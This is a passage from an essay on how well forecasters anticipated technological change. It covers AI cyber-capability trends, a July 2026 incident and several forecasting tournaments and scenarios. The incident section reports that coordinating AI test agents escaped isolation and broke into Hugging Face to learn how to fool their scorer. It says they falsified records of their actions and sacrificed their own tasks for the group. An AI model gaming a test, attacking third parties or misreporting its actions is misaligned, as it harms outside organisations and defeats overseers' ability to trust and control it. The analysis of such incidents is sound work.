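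### Whether defence experts foresaw it

The science writer Matt Ridley uses drones as an example to argue that nobody can foresee where innovation will lead. He claims that few defence experts writing even ten years ago realised how much drones would change war. He may be right that few did, but for the Pentagon the drone war was a misjudged outcome rather than an unknown unknown. About ten years ago, Scharre was testifying to the Senate, Hammes was publishing in a military journal, and two of the Pentagon's most senior officials were interested in cheap drones. Kott and Perconti's audit also found earlier military forecasts fairly accurate.

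The planners of 2013 had some excuse, because they were preparing mainly for the Asia-Pacific, where distances are far too great for a quadcopter. Hammes himself pointed out that aircraft took nearly twenty years to overtake the battleship, and that navies were right to keep investing in battleships at first, though it was hard to know when to switch.

Hammes repeated his general forecast in *Key Technologies and the Revolution of Small, Smart, and Cheap* (2020), fifteen months before the invasion. A planner who had believed him in 2016 would have bought more cheap drones and expected heavier losses in attacks over open ground, and both would have been sensible. The same planner might also have invested heavily in 3D printers and waited for autonomy to solve jamming, and would have had no particular reason to order optical fibre for drones.

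## AI agents and the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

Forecasters could learn little from price trends for cameras and batteries about what an army could do with a drone. Forecasters of AI-driven cyber attacks have had better evidence, because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, directly measures how well the models can carry out such attacks. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to. An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line, to work through a task in many steps without a person directing each one.

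The forecasts in this case looked months or a few years ahead, so they can't show how errors grow over decades. However, they show that a careful measurement of one capability can leave out a lot.

### How AISI measures cyber capability

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* sets out the method:

1. AISI collects self-contained tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. It estimates how long each would take a human expert. For over a third of the tasks it timed real experts, and for the rest it used experts' estimates.
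2. It runs each model on the tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.)
3. From the success rates, it works out the length of task that the model would complete 80% of the time. This length is the model's time horizon.
4. It fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models over time and calculates how long the horizon takes to double.

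Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If the doubling time is $d$ months, the horizon grows over $t$ months by a factor of

$$2^{t/d}$$

Over two years, a doubling time of 8 months gives an 8-fold increase, and one of 4.7 months gives a 34-fold increase. Anyone who used the curve to forecast two years ahead would have had to quadruple their forecast within three months. AISI warns that the curve is not a prediction.

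Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then performed well above both trends. AISI couldn't measure how far above because its test set had too few hard tasks. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI did not know whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

The research firm Lyptus also found an acceleration. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus estimated that these capabilities had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus used a 50% success rate instead of 80%, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable.

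AISI also runs larger tests that simulate an attack on a small company's network. The model starts with access to the network and nobody defends it, so AISI cautioned that its results do not show how well models would perform against defended, real-world systems.

### Forecasts of an AI intrusion

Other forecasters had asked more directly about AI break-ins. *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) is a question on Metaculus, a website where volunteers post probabilities. In July 2025, the median answer from 14 forecasters was July 2028. By November 2025, the median from 16 forecasters was November 2028, still three years away. They gave the event only a 25% chance of happening by April 2027.

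On an older Metaculus question, forecasters in October 2024 gave a 95% chance that such an intrusion would be reported before 2033. In a third version, Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024), forecasters gave a 5% chance that it would happen in the last three weeks of 2024, and it didn't. The groups were small, but they were nearly sure that the event would happen, and they mostly expected it to happen later than it did.

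### The breach

OpenAI published its account in August 2026, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. On the same day, three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which gives the results of six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The following account draws mainly on that paper.

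OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to exploit it to obtain a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards against cyber attacks to measure the models' full ability. On 8 July it started experiments that launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to be isolated from the rest. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and by the end of 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Around 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

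The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and, OpenAI reports, downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents had done it. The damage was small. Hugging Face said the only customer content accessed was five datasets that seemed connected with cyber tests (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf later told a conference in Helsinki that no critical data was stolen (ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*).

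The accounts differ on what the agents were looking for. Hugging Face's investigators and OpenAI describe a search for solutions to the test. But Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. Under the instructions, a flag obtained in any way other than the intended one would not count, and the agents assumed in their written reasoning that an automated scorer would check. They attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

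This version has better support because the three researchers had about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and wrote. But most were too long to read in full, so the researchers relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. They acknowledge that the copies made errors they were slow to catch, and that the same model had taken part in the attack.

### What combined, and what the trend measured

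Five things came together in July:

- Cyber skill. The agents found weaknesses in real software that its makers did not know about.
- A test that rewarded a score. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the intended weakness. An agent with an impossible task could pass only by cheating.
- Many agents running at once, some of them for days.
- Communication, which let each agent use what the others had found.
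- Links to real systems. The agents got from the test to the internet, and from there to a working business.

Communication changed what the other four could do. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, however long it ran. One reason is that some agents carried out experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, and passed the results to the rest.

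AISI's trend measured only the first item, for one agent at a time in a sealed setting. Its token limit was also low compared with July, when single transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens. A forecaster who had extended the trend perfectly from February would have known that models could soon do hacking that would take an expert a day, but could not have learned from the curve that they would pool their work or attack a company that had no part in the test.

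A model's skill and behaviour can also change independently. After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises the infrastructure around it during ExploitGym. OpenAI found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. The company has an interest in reassuring customers, but if its figure is even roughly right, the setting mattered at least as much as the skill AISI was tracking.

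OpenAI calls the breach the result of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages between agents. If those were independent, their joint probability would indeed be small. But the probability of two events is

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

where the last term is the chance of $B$ once $A$ has happened. Fewer than 4% of all the agents launched joined the attack, taking "tens of thousands" to mean at least 20,000. Among the 533 that were active on the message board while the attack was under way, more than 90% joined. Impossible tasks led agents to search for ways to cheat, the search led some of them to the message board, and nearly everyone on the board at the time joined the attack. Each step made the next much more likely, so multiplying three small numbers would badly underestimate the risk.

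### Other intrusions in 2026

Other companies' models also gained access to real organisations' systems that year. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, relays a report that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during tests run by the firm Irregular. In one case Gemini guessed passwords until one worked, and in the other two it found login details in a public repository. Irregular was also involved in similar incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had gained access to an outside organisation's working systems, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*.

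None of these accounts describes hundreds of cooperating agents, and guessing passwords is one of the oldest hacking techniques. A moderately skilled model with a task to finish and a way to reach the internet was apparently enough for an intrusion. OpenAI's case was bigger because it involved many agents that communicated with each other.

Numbers matter even when agents never communicate. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. If each incident was a single run and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one incident in $N$ runs is

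$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{47{,}000}\right)^{N}$$

The chance of at least one intrusion is about 2% in 1,000 runs and 63% in 47,000. A company could test a model a thousand times, see nothing alarming, and then have an intrusion when it ran the model many more times. These percentages are only a rough guide because they assume the runs were independent, but all three incidents came through one outside partner's test environment.

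METR has since documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state claims that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

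California alleges 80 losses of control, while OpenAI had publicly reported only 27. No court has tested the allegations, and IBTimes UK points out that a loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent in a training run allegedly reached an outside chatbot, and the run continued for two hours after OpenAI detected the episode. If the allegations are broadly true, such escapes are not rare, although nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face attack has come to light.

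### Whether anyone foresaw it

Since July, people have disagreed sharply about whether the breach was predictable. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls it "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. The state has to argue this to win its case, and OpenAI has reason to call the breach unexpected, so documents from before July are better evidence.

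Several earlier publications describe parts of what happened. OpenAI's September 2024 safety report on its o1 model describes a similar incident on a small scale. One hacking task was broken and could not be solved as intended, so the model probed the test system, found a badly configured part and used it to get the flag. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, a company discovers in early 2027 that its model could hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection if it ever escaped, though the model does not do this in the scenario. Ajeya Cotra, later one of the three investigators, came closest to describing the motive. Her 2022 essay on how AI might take over describes many copies of one model cooperating to seize control of whatever determined their reward.

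Even so, Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, lists five things she had wrong about the breach when the investigation began, after the breach was public. She had assumed that a few agents escaped separately, that reports of agents leaving notes for one another were probably garbled, and that the agents wanted the answers to the test. She had not expected agents to sacrifice their own tasks for the group, or to put so much work into falsifying records of what they had done.

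None of these earlier works describes hundreds of separately launched test agents organising themselves to attack an outside company for information about a scorer. That exact event may have been an unknown unknown for nearly everyone. But almost any event is unforeseen if described in enough detail, and a planner did not need these details. The useful forecast, that a model under test might break into a real organisation, was on several lists. Of the three kinds of surprise, the breach was mainly a misjudged one, because forecasters expected it about two years later than it happened.

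Some people at OpenAI had evidence of the agents' behaviour before the breach. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May. On 27 June staff investigated an alert, traced it to agents using a message board during the same test, and advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI says the significance of the messages was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. The case fits Browning's observation that when a project goes wrong, investigators commonly find that somebody on it knew about the problem.

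### Thirty years of predicted cyber catastrophe

Some forecasters now expect much worse. In October 2026 AI companies were reportedly rehearsing for the aftermath of a major AI catastrophe, most likely a cyber attack that would shut down banking, the internet, or even power and water. They expected it within 6 to 12 months. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, replies that American officials and consultants have told this story for thirty years and that it has kept failing to come true. He names several exercises and films, and public warnings ran alongside them:

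- In 1991 the security consultant Winn Schwartau warned Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor".
- In 1996 RAND published a scenario in which Iran launches devastating cyber attacks on its neighbours and the United States during a crisis in the Middle East.
- In 1997 the US military ran Eligible Receiver, an exercise in which government hackers played the enemy.
- In 2010 former officials took part in Cyber ShockWave, a televised simulation in which an attack disabled phones and electricity.
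- In 2012 the US Secretary of Defense, Leon Panetta, warned of a "cyber-Pearl Harbor".

The RAND scenario is Lawson's best example, because the United States has since gone to war with Iran. He judges that cyber attacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. He thinks such stories are a kind of marketing aimed at Congress, though he accepts that planning for disasters is sensible.

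Most of these were not strictly forecasts. People run war games to explore what would follow if something happened, and few of the warnings gave a date or a probability, so they can't be scored as wrong. Serious attacks have also occurred. Hackers cut power to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers for a few hours in December 2015, and in 2017 the NotPetya malware did damage that the White House put at about $10 billion. But neither attack resembled the collapse in the scenarios, and Lawson is right that people who treated such a collapse as imminent have been wrong every time.

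The breach does not refute him, because he is writing about catastrophes, and in this intrusion one company lost some code and had a difficult week. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, from a firm that sells security services, agrees with OpenAI that security managers should be alert, but not for the reasons OpenAI gives. The attack also came from inside a laboratory, where the agents had enormous computing power and reduced safeguards. The strongest models may so far have helped defenders more than attackers. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* points to a large rise in the number of serious software flaws that people are disclosing and fixing.

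What the breach weakens is the use of his record as a base rate. A crude rule for an event that has never happened in $n$ years puts its chance in the next year at

$$\frac{1}{n + 2}$$

which for 30 years is about 3%. The rule assumes that next year will be like the past ones. The attackers of those years were people, limited by their numbers and their working hours, who mostly wanted to steal or spy and had reasons to avoid causing a disaster. In July, software attacked a company with no human attacker at all. It did little harm partly because nothing in the test rewarded harm, and 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* argues that future incidents could be far more serious. That is a good reason to go above 3%, but one small breach gives no way to calculate how far above.

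People close to the breach have drawn opposite conclusions from it. Cotra feels that it is more than halfway from the cheating AI models did six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said in November that the probability of AI causing an existential catastrophe is close to zero (Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026)). Both are personal judgements without dates, but the AI companies reportedly expect a major attack by October 2027.

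## AI forecasting tournaments and scenarios since 2021

Other AI forecasters have tried to be more definite than Cotra and Delangue, mostly through tournaments and scenarios. In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for the same fixed questions, and the organisers score them as the outcomes arrive. In a scenario, an author describes how events might unfold together, often year by year. Scenarios are the more natural way to forecast interactions because they show one development causing another, but they are much harder to score.

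### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts and set 172 questions on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate technology. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record on short-range questions. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a later paper from the institute, they earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a US government tournament or doing very well on a public forecasting website.

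Over four stages, participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. The institute paid for accuracy and gave prizes for good written arguments. It could not wait to check forecasts for 2050 or 2100, so it used reciprocal scoring for those questions. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the others best got the highest scores. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, mentions some evidence that people who do well at this are also accurate at short range, but nobody knows whether that extends to long-range questions. The method does not reward someone for seeing a danger that everyone else has missed.

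The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament that defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population below 5,000. The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups differed most on AI. AI experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction through AI, while superforecasters gave 2.13% and 0.38%.

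Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views over four months of debate, although both had an incentive to share their best arguments. Members of RAND's 1964 panels had at least moved closer together on some items between rounds.

The experts also may not represent their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about AI, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Roughly half of the experts dropped out.

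The wording of a question can also change forecasts. When the institute asked members of the public for a percentage, the median answer for human extinction by 2100 was 5%. When it asked for odds and gave examples of rare events, the median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times smaller. Replying to comments on the announcement, an employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among experts, who had usually considered the subject before, and among superforecasters, who are used to small probabilities. This seems likely, but the effect was so large that even a small fraction of it would change the tournament's results.

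### Catastrophe from unlisted causes

Most of the questions about disaster named a cause. If the institute had simply added up the answers, its total would have excluded anything that was not on the list. But it asked about the total risk as a separate question, so the gap between that answer and the sum of the named causes gives a rough idea of how much risk people saw elsewhere. These are the superforecasters' medians for 2100:

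| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Natural and engineered pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Other natural disasters | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of these | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Any cause, as a separate question | 9.05% | 1% |

The named causes cover most of the risk of catastrophe but less than half of the risk of extinction. Medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for total risk, so the remaining 0.5% chance of extinction may not be risk that superforecasters assigned to unlisted causes. Suppose three forecasters consider two causes and assign no risk to any others. The first gives them 1% and 5%, the second gives them 5% and 1%, and the third gives 1% to both. The median for each cause is 1%, so the medians add up to 2%. But the forecasters' own totals are 6%, 6% and 2%, with a median of 6%.

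In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for the others, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The pathogen figures also come from a separate survey after the tournament. The gap is therefore weak evidence about unlisted causes. It shows only that the separate question left room for them, and psychologists' experiments with "anything else" categories suggest that people usually give such categories too little probability.

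The AI questions also allowed for unknown unknowns, because the deaths would count if AI caused them by any route, even an unforeseen one. Participants still had to guess how likely unforeseen routes were. The routes their teams discussed included engineered diseases, nuclear war, attacks on supply chains and tiny self-copying machines. Some forecasters also argued that advanced AI could develop technologies that nobody has yet contemplated.

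### The 2025 accuracy review

By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* summarises the results. AI progress was the biggest surprise. Three of the AI questions concerned benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models: MATH has competition mathematics problems, MMLU has exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long texts. Another asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The table gives the probabilities that forecasters had assigned to what happened:

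| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four outcomes depended on AI models improving quickly, so they weren't independent. If they had been, the superforecasters' figures would have put the chance of all four happening at 1 in 32,000, and the experts' figures at about 1 in 500. Because the outcomes were linked, the superforecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four. They had considered these outcomes but judged them too unlikely.

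Forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both areas, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Their better results on AI may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about their own fields.

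Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, forecasting no change and extrapolating the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. This made the test easy for the simple rules, and it covered horizons of only two or three years.

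The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to decide whose long-range forecasts to trust. It found almost no correlation between how accurate people were and how much risk they saw by 2100, so nobody can yet use the track record to choose between a 3% and a 0.38% chance of extinction through AI. More results are due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

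### The expert panel

Since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, about once a month. Most of the changes in their views over repeated surveys have been towards expecting faster progress.

At the end of 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon afterwards OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. The conclusion is probably right, but this example is weaker evidence than it looks. As a reader pointed out below the article, the set had only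 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 solved only two that no model had solved before.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026. The institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours.

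In the same survey, the median expert predicted that the figure would reach 8 hours in 2030. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings above the May record. If the measure doubled as fast as AISI's cyber measure did, it would reach 8 hours in about six and a half months. The comparison is rough because the two measures use different tasks, but the experts' date requires a sharp slowdown that they had little recent evidence for.

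The panel's forecasts for AGI are easy to misquote. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance of it by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The 2050 date therefore assumes that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is

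$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$$

and the chance reaches 50% only in about 2057, if it rises steadily between the dates the panel gave. This combines medians from different questions, so it is approximate. Superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner, in 2047, on the same assumption.

Definitions can move such dates much further. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites a large survey of AI researchers. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of the 69-year difference may come from how slowly the researchers expect employers to adopt technology, but Sarma and colleagues also found that different wordings of the same definition can move the date by 10 to 15 years.

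One of the panel's questions had no residual category. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Even the slow scenario was fairly ambitious, with AI able to do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and household robots able to make coffee and load a dishwasher. A panellist who expected less could not say so. The institute also reported the predicted shares as probabilities at first. This was a mistake, because a panellist who predicts that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario may be 51% or 99% sure of that prediction. The institute corrected its report after critics objected. One of its researchers defended the question as a compromise between completeness and length, and said that other questions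 in the survey covered a wider range.

The panel also estimated the chance that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put it at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow. If progress by 2030 is rapid, the 2030 figure rises to 1%. When forecasters explained how AI might do serious harm, they most often mentioned errors in critical infrastructure and cyber attacks. Because the question covers deaths from any AI-related cause, it can again include causes that nobody mentioned.

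### Harford on probabilities of doom

Tetlock is also involved in a newer project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI programs make the forecasts. The economist Tim Harford described it in the Financial Times in September 2026. The programs forecast AI disasters of different sizes, from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds up to the death of a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that large at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They put the chance of one from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%, which leaves at least 3.5% for causes other than AI. The superforecasters of 2022 gave 3.85% for any cause by 2050.

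Harford sees one clear advantage in this design: small disasters happen often enough to check the forecasts, and may offer some evidence about large ones. The programs have a decent record on ordinary questions. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that the best of them score 68.8 on the institute's index, where perfect forecasts would earn 100 and always answering 50% would earn 50. Typical superforecasters score 68.9, but they answered their questions in 2024 and the programs are answering different ones now, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.

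Any forecast of a disaster with several steps requires judging how likely one event is if another happens. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that AI programs had done significantly worse on these conditional questions about a year earlier. Researchers thought the programs had improved since but were still behind the best superforecasters on such questions.

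Harford mainly questions what a probability of doom is for. Tetlock's usual method depends on checking forecasts against outcomes, but nobody would be around to do that after human extinction. Harford quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" while admitting that nobody really knows how to estimate the probability. People also make forecasts to get attention or improve their reputations. Harford wonders whether exchanging such numbers leads to a serious conversation about AI or takes the place of one.

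He illustrates the limits of numbers with a story from Kees van der Heijden's 1996 book on scenarios. Planners at a large mainframe company had carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but had not thought seriously about whether that power would be in mainframes, laptops or games consoles. Their forecast could have been perfectly accurate without helping them decide what to build.

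AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that no validated method produces a probability of extinction through AI, so a government that acts on one can't properly justify its policy to the public. One of the two writers, Arvind, advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel and considers it extremely valuable, so they are not objecting to forecasting in general. Their objection applies most strongly to the headline figures for 2100, and much less to a forecast of an AI model's score next year, which anyone can check.

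### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of how AI might develop over the following five years. He wrote it alone during a weekend workshop and gave no ranges or alternatives, only one detailed future. He has since gone through it in an interview with the magazine Asterisk, and the forum LessWrong has published an independent evaluation. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, cites both and lists the main successes and failures:

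| Prediction | Nardo's verdict |
|---|---|
| Text predictors become chatbots, then write notes to themselves, then act as agents and teams of agents | Right |
| By 2023, AI revenue is enough to pay for training runs costing over $100 million | Right |
| The largest training run of 2024 takes about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations | Right |
| 2026 is the age of the AI assistant | Right |
| Chatbots talk about their feelings, and companies shape what they say | Right |
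| AI propaganda surges | Wrong about the scale |
| The internet splits into separate ideological systems | Wrong |
| AI censorship and personalised feeds sort people into bubbles | Wrong, at least as predicted |
| AI persuasion changes people's political views | Wrong |

These predictions are examples, so five successes out of nine would not be a meaningful success rate. Some are also easier to grade than others. The predicted size of the largest training run is a specific number, and a bold one to give three years ahead. "The age of the AI assistant" is as vague as some of the RAND panels' statements from 1964, and a sympathetic judge would count it as correct in any year with popular chatbots. The failures are more certain, because Kokotajlo concedes some of them himself. On persuasion, he says he was "probably just wrong about this".

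Even with that caution, the list is impressive. The first prediction describes a sequence in which each step made the next more useful. The second links technology to money, since companies could keep paying for larger models because earlier ones earned enough. Kokotajlo had therefore foreseen an interaction that a trend in model size alone would not have shown.

*AI 2027*, which he and others published in 2025, was a much larger effort by a team that spent months on quantitative models. Nardo judges its technical forecasts to be roughly on track. The team's later revisions are consistent with this, though a forecast can stay stable and still be wrong. The team reported in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (August 2026) that its expected dates had become slightly earlier. One milestone in its model is an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers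 than stop using AI to write code. No company is known to have reached that point, so the most important predictions in *AI 2027* are still open.

One political prediction has already failed. The scenario had China bringing its AI laboratories and computing power under central control by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

### Whether technology is easier to predict than politics

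Nardo argues from this record that people who took steady exponential trends seriously had an advantage when the main question was what AI would be able to do. Nardo thinks the answer now depends increasingly on politics, economics and culture, where such trends don't exist, and lists questions such as whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI, how the public will respond to warning shots and whether a crisis over Taiwan will disrupt the chip supply.

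The examples support the general pattern, but the division is less tidy than Nardo makes it. Kokotajlo was right about whether revenue would cover the cost of training, which is an economic question, and about what companies would let chatbots say about their feelings, which is partly a cultural one. His failure on persuasion may be partly technical, since he could have overestimated how persuasive the models would be. That would also help explain his failures on propaganda and bubbles, which both depend on AI being good at changing minds, so the four political failures would not be independent pieces of evidence.

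Other forecasters' records also complicate the claim that technology was easy to predict. The superforecasters and experts of 2022 were predicting technical progress when they gave Olympiad gold such low odds, and they were far too optimistic about hydrogen. Forecasts succeeded when they extrapolated particular trends that happened to continue. Kokotajlo is also well known partly because his scenario did well, and nobody has graded a representative sample of the scenarios people wrote in 2021.

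In every political failure on Nardo's list, Kokotajlo or his team predicted a dramatic change and things stayed closer to how they had been, a pattern Nardo doesn't mention. The internet did not split, and China did not centralise. A forecaster who extrapolated the technical trends and assumed that politics would stay the same would have done better on every item. Both of those simple rules also did well in the 2025 review.

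That combination would have worked badly in 2026, though. Nardo thinks politics was dormant until the middle of that year, and the Texas governor's pause on new data centres came in August. A no-change rule is right most of the time but fails when politics starts to affect technology. If Nardo is right that such shifts are becoming more common, the rule will fail more often. But Nardo's claim is a political forecast, and by Nardo's own argument it deserves less confidence than a technical one.

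Nardo also points out that *AI 2027* is less precise than the earlier scenario, despite the larger team and shorter horizon. It gives broad date ranges, with separate ones depending on whether the laboratories coordinate to control the pace. Nardo sees this as a sign that prediction is getting harder, but it could equally mean that the team had become more honest about its uncertainty. More tellingly, by Nardo's account, the team's models treat political reactions as fixed from outside. AI progress therefore can't provoke a government in these models, though Nardo expects that interaction to matter most.

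### Why a good scenario is almost certainly false

A detailed scenario makes so many claims that all of them will almost never come true together. Suppose it makes 50 independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being right. The expected number of correct claims is 45, which would be an outstanding record, but the chance that the whole scenario comes true is

$$0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$$

or about 1 in 200. A critic who finds one false detail in *AI 2027* has therefore shown very little. Nor does a long list of correct details show that the ending is likely.

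The claims in a good scenario are linked, though, as the steps in the Hugging Face breach were. If the first claim has a 90% chance and each later one has a 97% chance once all the earlier ones have come true, the chance that all of them come true rises to about 20%. The links can also make claims fail together. Extra detail makes a scenario more vivid and easier to believe, but adding a claim cannot make the whole scenario more probable.

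Scenarios are better judged by which parts proved accurate and whether the links between those parts were right. Sarma and colleagues give governments similar advice. They note that AI forecasting has few resolved predictions to calibrate against, and recommend using forecasts to decide which futures to prepare for rather than to plan around exact dates. They also want more conditional questions, such as how fast AI would progress under different policies, because officials can learn little from a bare probability about what a decision would change.

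### Questions nobody wrote and paths nobody imagined

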